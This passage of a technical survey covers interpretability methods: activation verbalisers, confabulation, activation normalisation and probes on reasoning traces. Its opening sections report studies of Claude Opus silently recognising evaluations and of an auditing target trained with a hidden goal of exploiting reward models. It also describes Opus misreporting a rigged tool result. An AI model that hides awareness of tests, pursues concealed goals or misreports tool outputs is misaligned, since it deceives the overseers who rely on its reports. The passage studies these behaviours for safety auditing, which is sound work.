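A second edit avoids the problem of the repeated word. A system prompt implied that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that led to more odd answers than a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice. They do not accept that the activation is a belief, because the vector could act like an added instruction. The original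 behaviour was also fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public service.

The language-switching case is more convincing because it led to a discovery in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions referred to the coming language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. One prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

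Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if a grading model found awareness of a test in any description. They flagged two of 50 internal transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate on ordinary user traffic was also low but not zero, but the rate on 10 of 16 evaluations was above 5%. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

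The 5% line is not far above what errors could produce. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 4.9% of transcripts would contain a false alarm. Much higher rates are more informative, as are changes between conditions. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. More realistic prompts lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, though some differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations may represent only that a prompt looks artificial, in which case the measure would respond to these changes in the same way.

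The method also misses awareness that the model expresses in writing. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the text did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

The auditing benchmark tests whether descriptions help an investigator. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. It had learned about the flaws from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it established that the target knew its habits exploited known flaws. With an NLA, the investigator could succeed without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The NLA gave no benefit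 when the investigator could search only the pretraining data, where it found the fictitious study almost at once. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the investigator found.

This verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights also contained information about the fictitious study. When a description names the study, that knowledge may come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. An auditor can use the clue either way, but it is weaker evidence of what the target represented at that moment.

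### Confabulation

Verbalisers confabulate, which means that their output presents invented details in the same way as real ones. For example, the NLA's output for a passage on Korean royal history falsely stated that the passage named a particular chronicle. Such errors are usually related to the subject of the text. According to Zhang and Turner, the claims in the output of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

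Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. The share of false claims is probably lower, because a claim about a word the model plans to write could be true without support in the text. Lek and colleagues also found that contradicted or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate. The two studies used different models and judges, but neither found that training reduces confabulation.

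Flow-NLA lowered the share from 78% to 61% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with almost no loss of useful information. Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for the last 50 rounds of training and got more accurate descriptions. When they did it throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague.

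Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across tokens were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so real content tends to appear in several of them, while an invented name often depends on which words the verbaliser happened to sample. But a verbaliser can also make the same mistake at several tokens, and some real content appears at only one.

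In one audit, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy there, not that it had planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method that traces which internal features affect an output confirmed this.

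The same kinds of check apply to the team problem. Suppose that a verbaliser describes the activation at the end of "After the first round it has 3 + 4 = 7 members" and makes these four claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The text is a word problem about a growing team | Compare it with the prompt, which confirms it |
| The team is a chess club | Compare it with the prompt, which doesn't mention chess |
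| The current total is 7 | The text already contains the 7, so the claim adds nothing; describe the equals sign instead, and see whether 7 becomes 8 when the team recruits 5 |
| The model will triple the total next | Sample more descriptions here and at neighbouring tokens, ask a text-only model for its guess, then patch or steer the activation |

The last claim is the most valuable, and comparing it with the prompt can't confirm it. The false detail about a chess club doesn't refute the claim, but it is a reason to test the claim further before accepting it.

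### Comparing descriptions across prompts

Verbalisers turn activations from any prompt into text that a program can search, count or sort. A researcher can count mentions of Russian in five unrelated transcripts, or measure rates of test awareness on 16 evaluations, without first finding a direction for each property. One verbaliser can also work on several versions of a model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers trained on four base models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in fine-tuned copies that were not used in their training.

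Comparing unrelated models is harder because each model needs its own verbaliser. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral verbaliser on Llama's activations, it answered 0% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for a Llama verbaliser. A difference between two models' descriptions may therefore come from the verbalisers rather than the models. With oracles, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question moved scores by up to 10 percentage points, so every prompt should get the same question.

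The amount of text an NLA generates limits how much of a trace a researcher can describe. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 234-token trace would take about 117,000. Describing the average of several neighbouring activations takes fewer tokens, but Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made some content easier to detect and other content harder. It became easier to detect that a model had made up a value, because this shows in the activations throughout the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Researchers comparing traces therefore have to use the same rule for choosing and averaging positions in each.

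Confabulation can also create an apparent difference between sets of prompts that doesn't exist in the model. If a verbaliser tends to add "exam question" to any passage with multiple-choice options, the model will seem more aware of being tested when it reads quizzes than when it reads emails. Real user messages in the same format as the quizzes would be a fairer control. The researcher can then hand-check a sample of descriptions from both sets and compare their rates of false claims before interpreting any difference in how often they mention tests.

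## Putting activation vectors on a common scale

Researchers can also compare two activations without a probe or a verbaliser by measuring how close the vectors are, usually with cosine similarity. With raw activations, however, cosine similarity can be close to its maximum of 1 for almost any two tokens. A few very large values usually cause this, and researchers need to correct them before comparing activations across prompts, layers or models.

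### Rogue dimensions and attention sinks

Cosine similarity is a sum in which dimension i contributes u_i v_i / (|u||v|). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT and two other models of the time. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 supplied about 99% of the average similarity. They called such dimensions "rogue". In the last layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

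Rogue dimensions raise cosine similarities and, because their values vary a great deal, also change which pairs look most alike. A dimension that was always exactly 180 would raise every cosine but hardly change the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero, however, barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. The similarity scores had mostly reflected information that had little effect on those predictions, such as whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

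Four made-up activations with three dimensions show the problem:

a = (100, 1, 0), b = (102, 1, 0), c = (100, 0, 1), d = (102, 0, 1).

The last two numbers are the same in a and b, and are swapped in c and d. All six cosines still exceed 0.999 because the first number is so much larger than the others.

The first token of a text causes a related problem in current models. Many attention heads put much of their weight on it regardless of what it is, so researchers call it an attention sink. A common explanation is that each head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant information to fetch puts its weight where it has little effect. The activation at this position is often far longer than those at other positions. Suppose it has length 1,000 and the next nine activations each have length 10. In the average of all ten, the first token contributes a vector of length 100, and the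 other nine together contribute at most 9. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that the cosine between such averages was about 1.000 even for random pairs of words, and therefore left out the first token.

That activation should be left out of the comparison but kept in the model, because the rest of the output broke down when Cárdenas Piepereit replaced it during generation.

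Vector lengths also differ between models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures the standard deviation of these lengths as a percentage of the mean, three quarters of the way up each network.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
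| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat version | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The values in the middle column are so high mainly because they pool the first token with the rest. Activation vectors also get longer with depth, since every layer adds to the residual stream. A distance of 20 between two activations, or a steering coefficient of 10, may therefore be large in one layer and negligible in another.

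### What each correction removes

Most corrections use statistics from a reference set of activations. In the table below, μ is the mean vector of that set, s_i is the standard deviation of dimension i, Σ is the covariance matrix, and p is the top principal component, the unit vector along which the activations vary most. The reference set is the four vectors themselves, except in the last row, where a and b come from one response and c and d from another.

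| Correction | Formula | a and b | a and c | a and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| Centring | h − μ | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Standardisation | (h_i − μ_i) / s_i | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Removing the top component | (h − μ) − (p·(h − μ)) p | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit length | h / \|h\| | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| Rank correlation | Correlate the ranks of the h_i | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
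| Standardisation within one response | As above, with that response's own μ and s | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Whether a is closer to b or to c depends on the correction. Removing the top component gives the best answer if the first number reflects only the token's position, because the difference between 100 and 102 is then noise. But it also removes that difference when the difference is what the study is about.

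**Centring** subtracts the mean of the reference activations. Here the mean is (101, 0.5, 0.5), so a becomes (−1, 0.5, −0.5) and c becomes (−1, −0.5, 0.5). The first number is now only twice as large as the others, rather than a hundred times, but that is still enough to make a look more like c. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same limitation when they compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied too much.

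More recent evidence comes from Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*. They gave eight open models a noun and 16 candidates, asked for the two most closely related to it, and repeated this across 5,000 nouns. From these choices and several other predictors, they then predicted how similar the activations of unseen nouns would be. With centred activations, the predictors explained 58.7% of the variance, up from 50.3% without centring. Most of the increase came from the other predictors, which included the activations of other models. But the extra variance explained by the model's own choices also rose, from 0.4% to 2.2%. (The comparison isn't exact, because centring changes the similarities to be predicted as well.)

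**Standardisation** also divides by the standard deviations, here (1, 0.5, 0.5). The four vectors become

a = (−1, 1, −1), b = (1, 1, −1), c = (−1, −1, 1), d = (1, −1, 1).

Now a and b agree in two of the three dimensions, so their cosine is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. The cosine of a and c, which agree only in the first, is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, and a and d are exact opposites. Standardisation was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, but it discards the relative sizes of the dimensions, so a dimension that contains mostly rounding noise counts as much as any other.

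**Whitening** also removes correlations between dimensions. In the example, the second number is always 1 minus the third, so the two carry the same information, which standardisation counts twice and whitening counts once. But whitening requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions, and few studies have enough activations to do this.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitening to compare two directions in Qwen models. One direction, r, separates correct from incorrect reasoning, and the other, q, separates refusing a harmful request from complying. Their measure was

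cos_w(r, q) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ q / √((rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r)(qᵀ Σ⁻¹ q)).

It was negative from layer 10 up in a 3-billion-parameter model and from layer 4 up in a 7-billion-parameter one. They conclude that training a model to reason better tends to push its activations away from refusal.

However, they estimated Σ from only 600 activations, and the smaller model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. Six hundred points can vary in at most 599 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,449 directions. To make Σ invertible, they added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. The calculation then weights each of these zero-variance directions by 1/0.001 = 1,000, more than any direction in which the activations did vary. The result may therefore depend on the choice of 0.001. Repeating the calculation with other constants, or with several thousand prompts, would show whether it does.

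**Removing the top components** deletes the directions of greatest variation, which often include the rogue dimensions. Choosing how many to remove takes judgement. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred dimensions, but removing only one worked better in RoBERTa's last layer. The largest component may also be the property of interest, such as refusal in a set made up half of refusals and half of answers.

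Scaling activations to **unit length** leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths, but it does affect distances, averages and probes. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models, with four datasets. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the activations to unit length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This was also true of Gemma, whose lengths vary most. For these properties, discarding the length loses almost no useful information. Length could matter more for other properties, since it can identify the first token by itself.

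Length also matters when a researcher puts a vector back into the model. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly while keeping every vector at its original length, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) rose to about 152 times its normal value. Making the steered vectors 20% longer reduced this to about 84 times, with little effect on how well the steering worked.

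**Rank correlation** replaces each number by its rank within its own vector, so both a and b become (3, 2, 1). It needs no reference set, and no single value can dominate. But it discards the difference between 100 and 102, and a rogue dimension still takes the top or bottom rank nearly every time. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, it improved on the raw cosine in every layer, though often by less than standardisation did.

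**Standardisation within one response** uses the mean and standard deviation over the tokens of that response alone. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, chose it to remove baseline levels that differ from one response to the next. For dimension i at token t, they computed

(h_(t,i) − μ_i) / (s_i + ε),

where ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. They then averaged the results over each paragraph, and trained a probe to predict how much the paragraph had raised or lowered the model's chance of a correct answer. The method suits a question about changes within a response, but it erases differences between responses. In the example, the second and third numbers never change within a response, so they all become 0, and a becomes identical to c.

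### Which activations to take the mean over

The choice of reference set determines what a comparison can show, whichever formula the researcher uses.

| Mean taken over | What it removes | What can then be compared |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts in the study | What every prompt shares, such as the template | Activations from different prompts |
| All responses to one prompt | The topic and wording of the question | Different attempts at the same question |
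| One response | The overall level of that response | Steps within it |
| One side of a contrast pair | The average difference between the two sides | Examples on the same side |

The mean activation depends on the mix of prompts. If nine in ten are arithmetic problems, the mean will be close to a typical arithmetic activation, and the other prompts will look more unusual than they would in a balanced set. Results from two studies are comparable only if both use the same reference set and the same rule for choosing token positions. Zhu and colleagues computed their covariance from activations at the ends of prompts but their two directions from the ends of complete answers, where activations may vary differently.

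Subtracting the mean activation vector over all attempts at a question from each attempt's vector is a simple way to control for the question. This can help show how right and wrong attempts at the team problem differ, but not whether the team problem is harder than another problem.

A mean over a whole response includes tokens after the step under study. If a model finds its answer in the last paragraph and some dimension rises sharply there, the mean rises too, and subtracting it lowers the values in the first paragraph. A probe could then "predict" the ending from the first paragraph. Finding when information first appears therefore requires a mean from other responses, or one over only the tokens so far. The same is true of monitoring during generation, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

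Centring each side of a contrast pair separately removes the average difference between the sides, which helps only if that difference is irrelevant to what the researcher is looking for. Suppose a researcher adds "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and wants a direction for whether the answer is true. Centring the two sets of copies separately removes the difference between the words and leaves the difference between true and false, provided that "Yes" is right about half the time. But if the sides are refusals and answers, and the researcher wants a direction for refusal, separate centring removes the average difference that defines it. Separate centring also requires knowing which side a new example belongs to, which is what a refusal probe is meant to detect.

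### Fitting the scaler and saving it

The scaler is the set of fitted statistics, such as the means and standard deviations. A researcher should fit it on the training data and apply the same numbers to the test data, because fitting it on both lets information about the test set leak into training. Schiekiera and colleagues, for example, computed the mean from the 80% of nouns used for training and applied it to the other 20%. They also avoided a common reweighting of the models' word choices in this test, because it uses totals over the whole vocabulary.

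Including test examples when computing the mean usually makes little difference if the dataset has thousands of examples from one source. The risk is greater with a small dataset, or with whitening, which estimates far more parameters from the data.

Fitting a new scaler on the test set alone can do more harm. Suppose that in one dimension harmless prompts have values near 4 and attacks have values near 6. With equal numbers of each, the training mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1. After scaling, harmless prompts are near −1 and attacks are near +1, and the probe flags anything above 0. If a test batch contains only harmless prompts, a scaler fitted to that batch subtracts a mean of about 4, so the scaled values spread out around 0 and the probe flags about half of the prompts. The original scaler would have put them near −1. With a single prompt, a new scaler doesn't work because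 every dimension becomes 0 divided by 0.

The scaler therefore has to be saved with the probe. For a standardised linear probe, it is safer still to build the scaler into the weights:

Σ_i w_i (h_i − μ_i)/s_i + b = Σ_i (w_i/s_i) h_i + (b − Σ_i w_i μ_i/s_i).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on raw activations, so there is no separate scaler to save. Unit-length scaling can't be absorbed into the probe this way, because it divides each vector by its own length. If it was used, the saved file should note that it must be applied before the probe. The file should also record the model version, layer and token positions used for fitting.

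### Comparing different models

None of these corrections makes the activations of two unrelated models comparable number by number. The models may have different numbers of dimensions, and the 1,000th dimension of one has no particular relation to the 1,000th of the other. Researchers instead run the same texts through both models and compare how the texts' activations are positioned relative to one another in each model. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with one row per text and every column centred.

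Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of texts in one model with those in the other. Its linear version is

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|),

where |·| is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other.

Zhu and colleagues used CKA to find the layers that fine-tuning had changed. In layer 23 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was 0.920 on harmless prompts and 0.819 on harmful ones, so the change, measured as 1 − CKA, was more than twice as large on harmful prompts. The ratio was almost the same in layer 6, but both changes there were below 0.03, too small to mean much. CKA can show which layers' activations are arranged differently after fine-tuning, but it can't show what the difference consists of.

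Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R that minimises |X − YR|, where X and Y are the two models' activation tables, and uses the remaining error to measure how different the models are. The rotation also maps one model's activations onto the other's, so a researcher can try a probe from one model on the other. Both tables need the same number of dimensions, so a researcher may have to pad the smaller one with zeros. A rotation can't correct for a model that stretches some directions more than others.

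Nearest-neighbour overlap asks whether the same texts are close together in both models. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k nearest neighbours of text i in each, the overlap is

|N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

averaged over all texts. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model with the combined similarities of the other seven. For the 5 nearest of 5,000 nouns, the overlap was 51%, when chance would give 0.1%. For the 200 nearest it was 56%, but chance would already give 4%. The measure is insensitive to scale, and it ignores both the distances to the neighbours and everything further away.

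These measures can give conflicting results. Cárdenas Piepereit applied all three to the middle layers of two small models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and to untrained copies with random weights. Higher numbers mean greater similarity.

| Models | CKA | Procrustes | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Untrained | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.06 |

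Taken at face value, the CKA and Procrustes scores mean that training made the models far less alike. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. The small sample could also explain why the untrained models scored high. The study used 24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 items, while the models have roughly 800 dimensions. Random vectors with that many dimensions are all nearly at right angles to one another, so any two sets of them have almost the same table of similarities. For 48 such vectors, CKA would be about 800/(800 + 48) = 0.94 even if the two sets had nothing in common. Shuffling the rows of Y, so that the texts no longer match, gives a baseline for this effect. If CKA stays high after shuffling, the original score is not evidence of shared content.

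A good match between two models also doesn't mean that one can use the other's activations. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate activations between three pairs of models. The translated activations identified the right question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activation into the second model as it wrote, and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the right question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this worked in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the activation came from a different question. It never worked for the two pairs with Mistral 7B as the second model, although their translations were just as accurate.

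## Comparing steps across prompts and across traces of different length

Even when activations are on a common scale, a researcher has to decide which ones to compare. Matching steps by number can pair steps that serve different purposes, because the third step of one trace may still be setting up the problem while the third step of another contains the main calculation. A probe that seems to track the reasoning may also be detecting only which questions are easy.

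### Matching steps by number

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied how well step numbers organise activations. They gave GSM8K questions to three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They prompted the models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. Sun and colleagues generated one greedy trace per question, replayed it, and took the activation at the token just before each marker. The activation before "Step 3:" therefore comes from the end of the second step.

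For each step number and layer, a linear probe was trained to separate that step from all the others. The probes for steps 1 and 2 were more than 99% accurate from nearly the lowest layer. Later steps became easier to separate in higher layers. For step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58% and 77%, depending on the model, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version of the model mostly worked on the other two. The result for step 1 means little, because the token before "Step 1:" is at or next to the end of the prompt, where every question has the same template text.

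The probes might detect the required format, so Sun and colleagues also tried a prompt without formatting instructions. The chat model still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5% of its answers. For the rest, Sun and colleagues used paragraph breaks, line breaks, list numbers or the ends of sentences as boundaries. The activations differed considerably from those under the original prompt, with a mean cosine of about 0.41. The probes were still 83% to 93% accurate in their best layers without retraining. Probes trained on shuffled step labels averaged 59%.

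That control is too easy to beat. If every answer has five steps and an answer marker, each probe has to pick out one activation in six, and a rule that always answers "no" would be right 83% of the time. The shuffled probes did worse than this because the training gave both classes equal weight, which discourages a probe from always answering "no". If the test counted every activation equally, the free-form results are not clearly better than always answering "no". AUC, or the average of the accuracies on the two classes, would show whether they are. The near-perfect scores on formatted traces are well above 83%, so this problem doesn't affect them.

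Sun and colleagues then compared right and wrong solutions. In the final layer, the distance between the activations for steps 1 and 2 averaged about 170 for both. The distance between the last step and the answer marker averaged 115 for right solutions and 102 for wrong ones. A linear classifier using these late activations predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of up to 0.87. Classifiers using only the early steps averaged about 0.63, and the number of steps alone gave 0.65. But the model has usually written its result by the answer marker, so the late classifier is closer to checking a finished solution than to forecasting one.

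The correctness classifier also transferred much less well than the step probes. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on competition mathematics, 0.64 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and 0.60 on free-form GSM8K answers. The GSM8K drop came from a change of format alone, so the classifier seems to have relied partly on format.

### A score that only identifies the question

With one trace per question, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is also a comparison between two questions. For example, suppose a model solves question A 90% of the time and question B 10% of the time, and a researcher samples 100 traces of each. A score that is 1 for every trace of A and 0 for every trace of B has no information about any individual trace. Pooling the traces gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which make 10,000 pairs. The AUC gives half credit for a tied pair.

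| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 9,000/10,000 = 0.90. Within either question, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation:

AUC_pooled = λ AUC_within + (1 − λ) AUC_between,

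where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the between-question AUC is 8,100/8,200 = 0.988, which again gives 0.90. With one trace per question, λ is 0, and the pooled AUC depends entirely on comparisons between questions. Sampling more traces doesn't solve this by itself. In a set of 500 equally difficult questions, only one pair in 500 comes from the same question, no matter how many traces there are of each. The within-question AUC has to be computed separately.

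He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, did this for four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 32 traces per question and trained a linear probe on activations from about 15% of the way through each trace. They then tested it on new questions, both by pooling all the traces and by comparing only traces of the same question. (Their printed formula gives ties no credit, so anyone who reuses it should add the half credit.) These are the average AUCs over the four models:

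| Questions | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH, logic puzzles about the order of three objects | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The AUC fell by at least 0.13 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the other, a DeepSeek reasoning model on GSM8K, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

Bulut found an even larger gap with far more traces per question, using 256 traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of 128 competition problems. After only four tokens of the answer, a probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. By the 32nd token, the pooled AUC had dropped to about 0.55. Bulut's explanation is that the first activations of an answer still contain a lot of information about the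 prompt, which fades as the model writes.

Problem difficulty alone can produce scores as high as those of published probes. Bulut predicted the success of each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces from the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUC of 0.873 without using the trace itself. The method works only as a baseline for traces pooled across problems, because within a problem it always ranks wrong traces above right ones. If three of four attempts are right, it scores each right trace 2/3 and the wrong one 3/3.

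### Whether any signal remains within a question

A probe trained on traces pooled across problems can score well by detecting difficulty, so even if it fails within a problem, a different direction might still separate right from wrong attempts. Bulut looked for one by subtracting each problem's mean activation and training a new probe. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached an AUC of only 0.556 after 32. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong traces were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

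*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the best evidence for an early signal. Kirin studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of its answers to logic puzzles, leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion. In 73 test pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval: 64% to 83%).

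Much of this signal seems to come from how early an answer states its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The model may move quickly towards some wrong answers in a way that is already detectable in the first 48 tokens. The difference is also detectable in the text, since a simple word-frequency classifier ranked 75% of the 73 test pairs correctly. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, and the interval included chance.

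### Aligning traces by relative progress

He and colleagues call their own method PAIR, for Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning. It compares right and wrong traces of the same question, and it matches steps by how far through the trace they come. If a trace has L steps and there are K phases, step j belongs to phase

b = 1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1) / max(L − 1, 1)).

K is the most common number of steps in the training traces. With K = 5, the second step of a three-step trace gives 1 × 4/2 = 2, which puts it in phase 3. The three steps fall in phases 1, 3 and 5. The second step of a seven-step trace gives 1 × 4/6 = 0.67, which rounds to 1 and puts it in phase 2. The seven steps fall in phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

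The solution to the team problem shown earlier had seven sentences. The table lines it up with a possible three-step solution.

| Phase | Seven-step trace | Three-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States what the problem asks for | 3 + 4 = 7 members |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7; then the mistake, 7 + 2 = 9 | None |
| 3 | "Wait", there are 14 new members | 7 × 2 = 14 new members |
| 4 | 7 + 14 = 21; then the check | None |
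| 5 | The team has 21 people | 7 + 14 = 21 |

Matching by phase pairs the two steps that find the 14 new members, whereas matching by step number would have paired the mistaken 9 with the final 21.

The formula can cause trouble in code when a trace has only one step or when a result ends in .5. A single step goes into phase 1, even though it is also the last step. With nine steps, every second result ends in .5. Python's `round()` rounds these halves to the nearest even number, while many other programs round them up, so the same step can get a different phase depending on the program.

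For each phase, PAIR trains a linear score s on pairs of activations from the same question, h⁺ from a right trace and h⁻ from a wrong one. It minimises

−Σ log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)),

plus a penalty on large weights. Because the score is linear, only the difference h⁺ − h⁻ matters. If an activation were simply the sum of a part for the question and a part for the attempt, the question's part would cancel. In practice, the same mistake may look different in different questions, and subtraction doesn't remove that.

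On new questions, the last phase's score had within-question AUCs between 0.61 and 0.94. He and colleagues compared it with several probes they had trained on pooled questions. In the most informative comparison, with a probe that used the activations just before the answer, PAIR did better in 10 of 12 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. But the pooled probes learned from one greedy trace per question, while PAIR learned from up to 128 pairs per question, so part of its lead may come from having more data. The last phase is also the easiest to align, because every trace with more than one step ends there. These results therefore support training within questions but hardly test whether the middle phases match.

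A clustering test bears more directly on alignment. When He and colleagues grouped activations from different questions by step number, the groups matched the activations' clusters with a normalised mutual information of 0.36, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect one. When they grouped activations from a single question by phase, the figure rose to 0.53. But the second test switched both from step number to phase and from many questions to one, and activations from a single question may form clearer clusters under any grouping. Grouping by step number within a single question would show how much of the gain comes from the phases.

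He and colleagues also used the directions to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They pushed an activation towards "right" only when its score was low for its phase. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH, and from 74.6% to 76.0% on the logic puzzles. The GSM8K percentages correspond to 150 questions, on which steering corrected 12 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. Sixteen fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. On the puzzles, steering corrected 11 answers and spoiled 10. These results are weak evidence that the particular directions matter, because steering was compared with no steering rather than with an equally large push in a random direction.

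The experiment also gives little support for using a separate direction for each phase. On MATH and the logic puzzles, steering through all the phases had exactly the same effect on accuracy as steering in phase 1 alone. Steering in the last phase, where right and wrong traces are easiest to tell apart, corrected no answers on any of the three datasets. He and colleagues point out that early steering can affect all later reasoning.

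### Where relative progress misleads

A step's phase depends on text the model has not yet written. If the model adds three more checks to the end of the seven-step solution, bringing it to ten steps, the "Wait" step moves from phase 3 to phase 2, and 7 + 14 = 21 moves from phase 4 to phase 3, although the activations at those steps do not change. If wrong traces tend to run longer, the researcher will compare an earlier kind of step in right traces with a later kind in wrong ones, or the reverse. A probe could then separate right traces from wrong ones by the kind of step alone.

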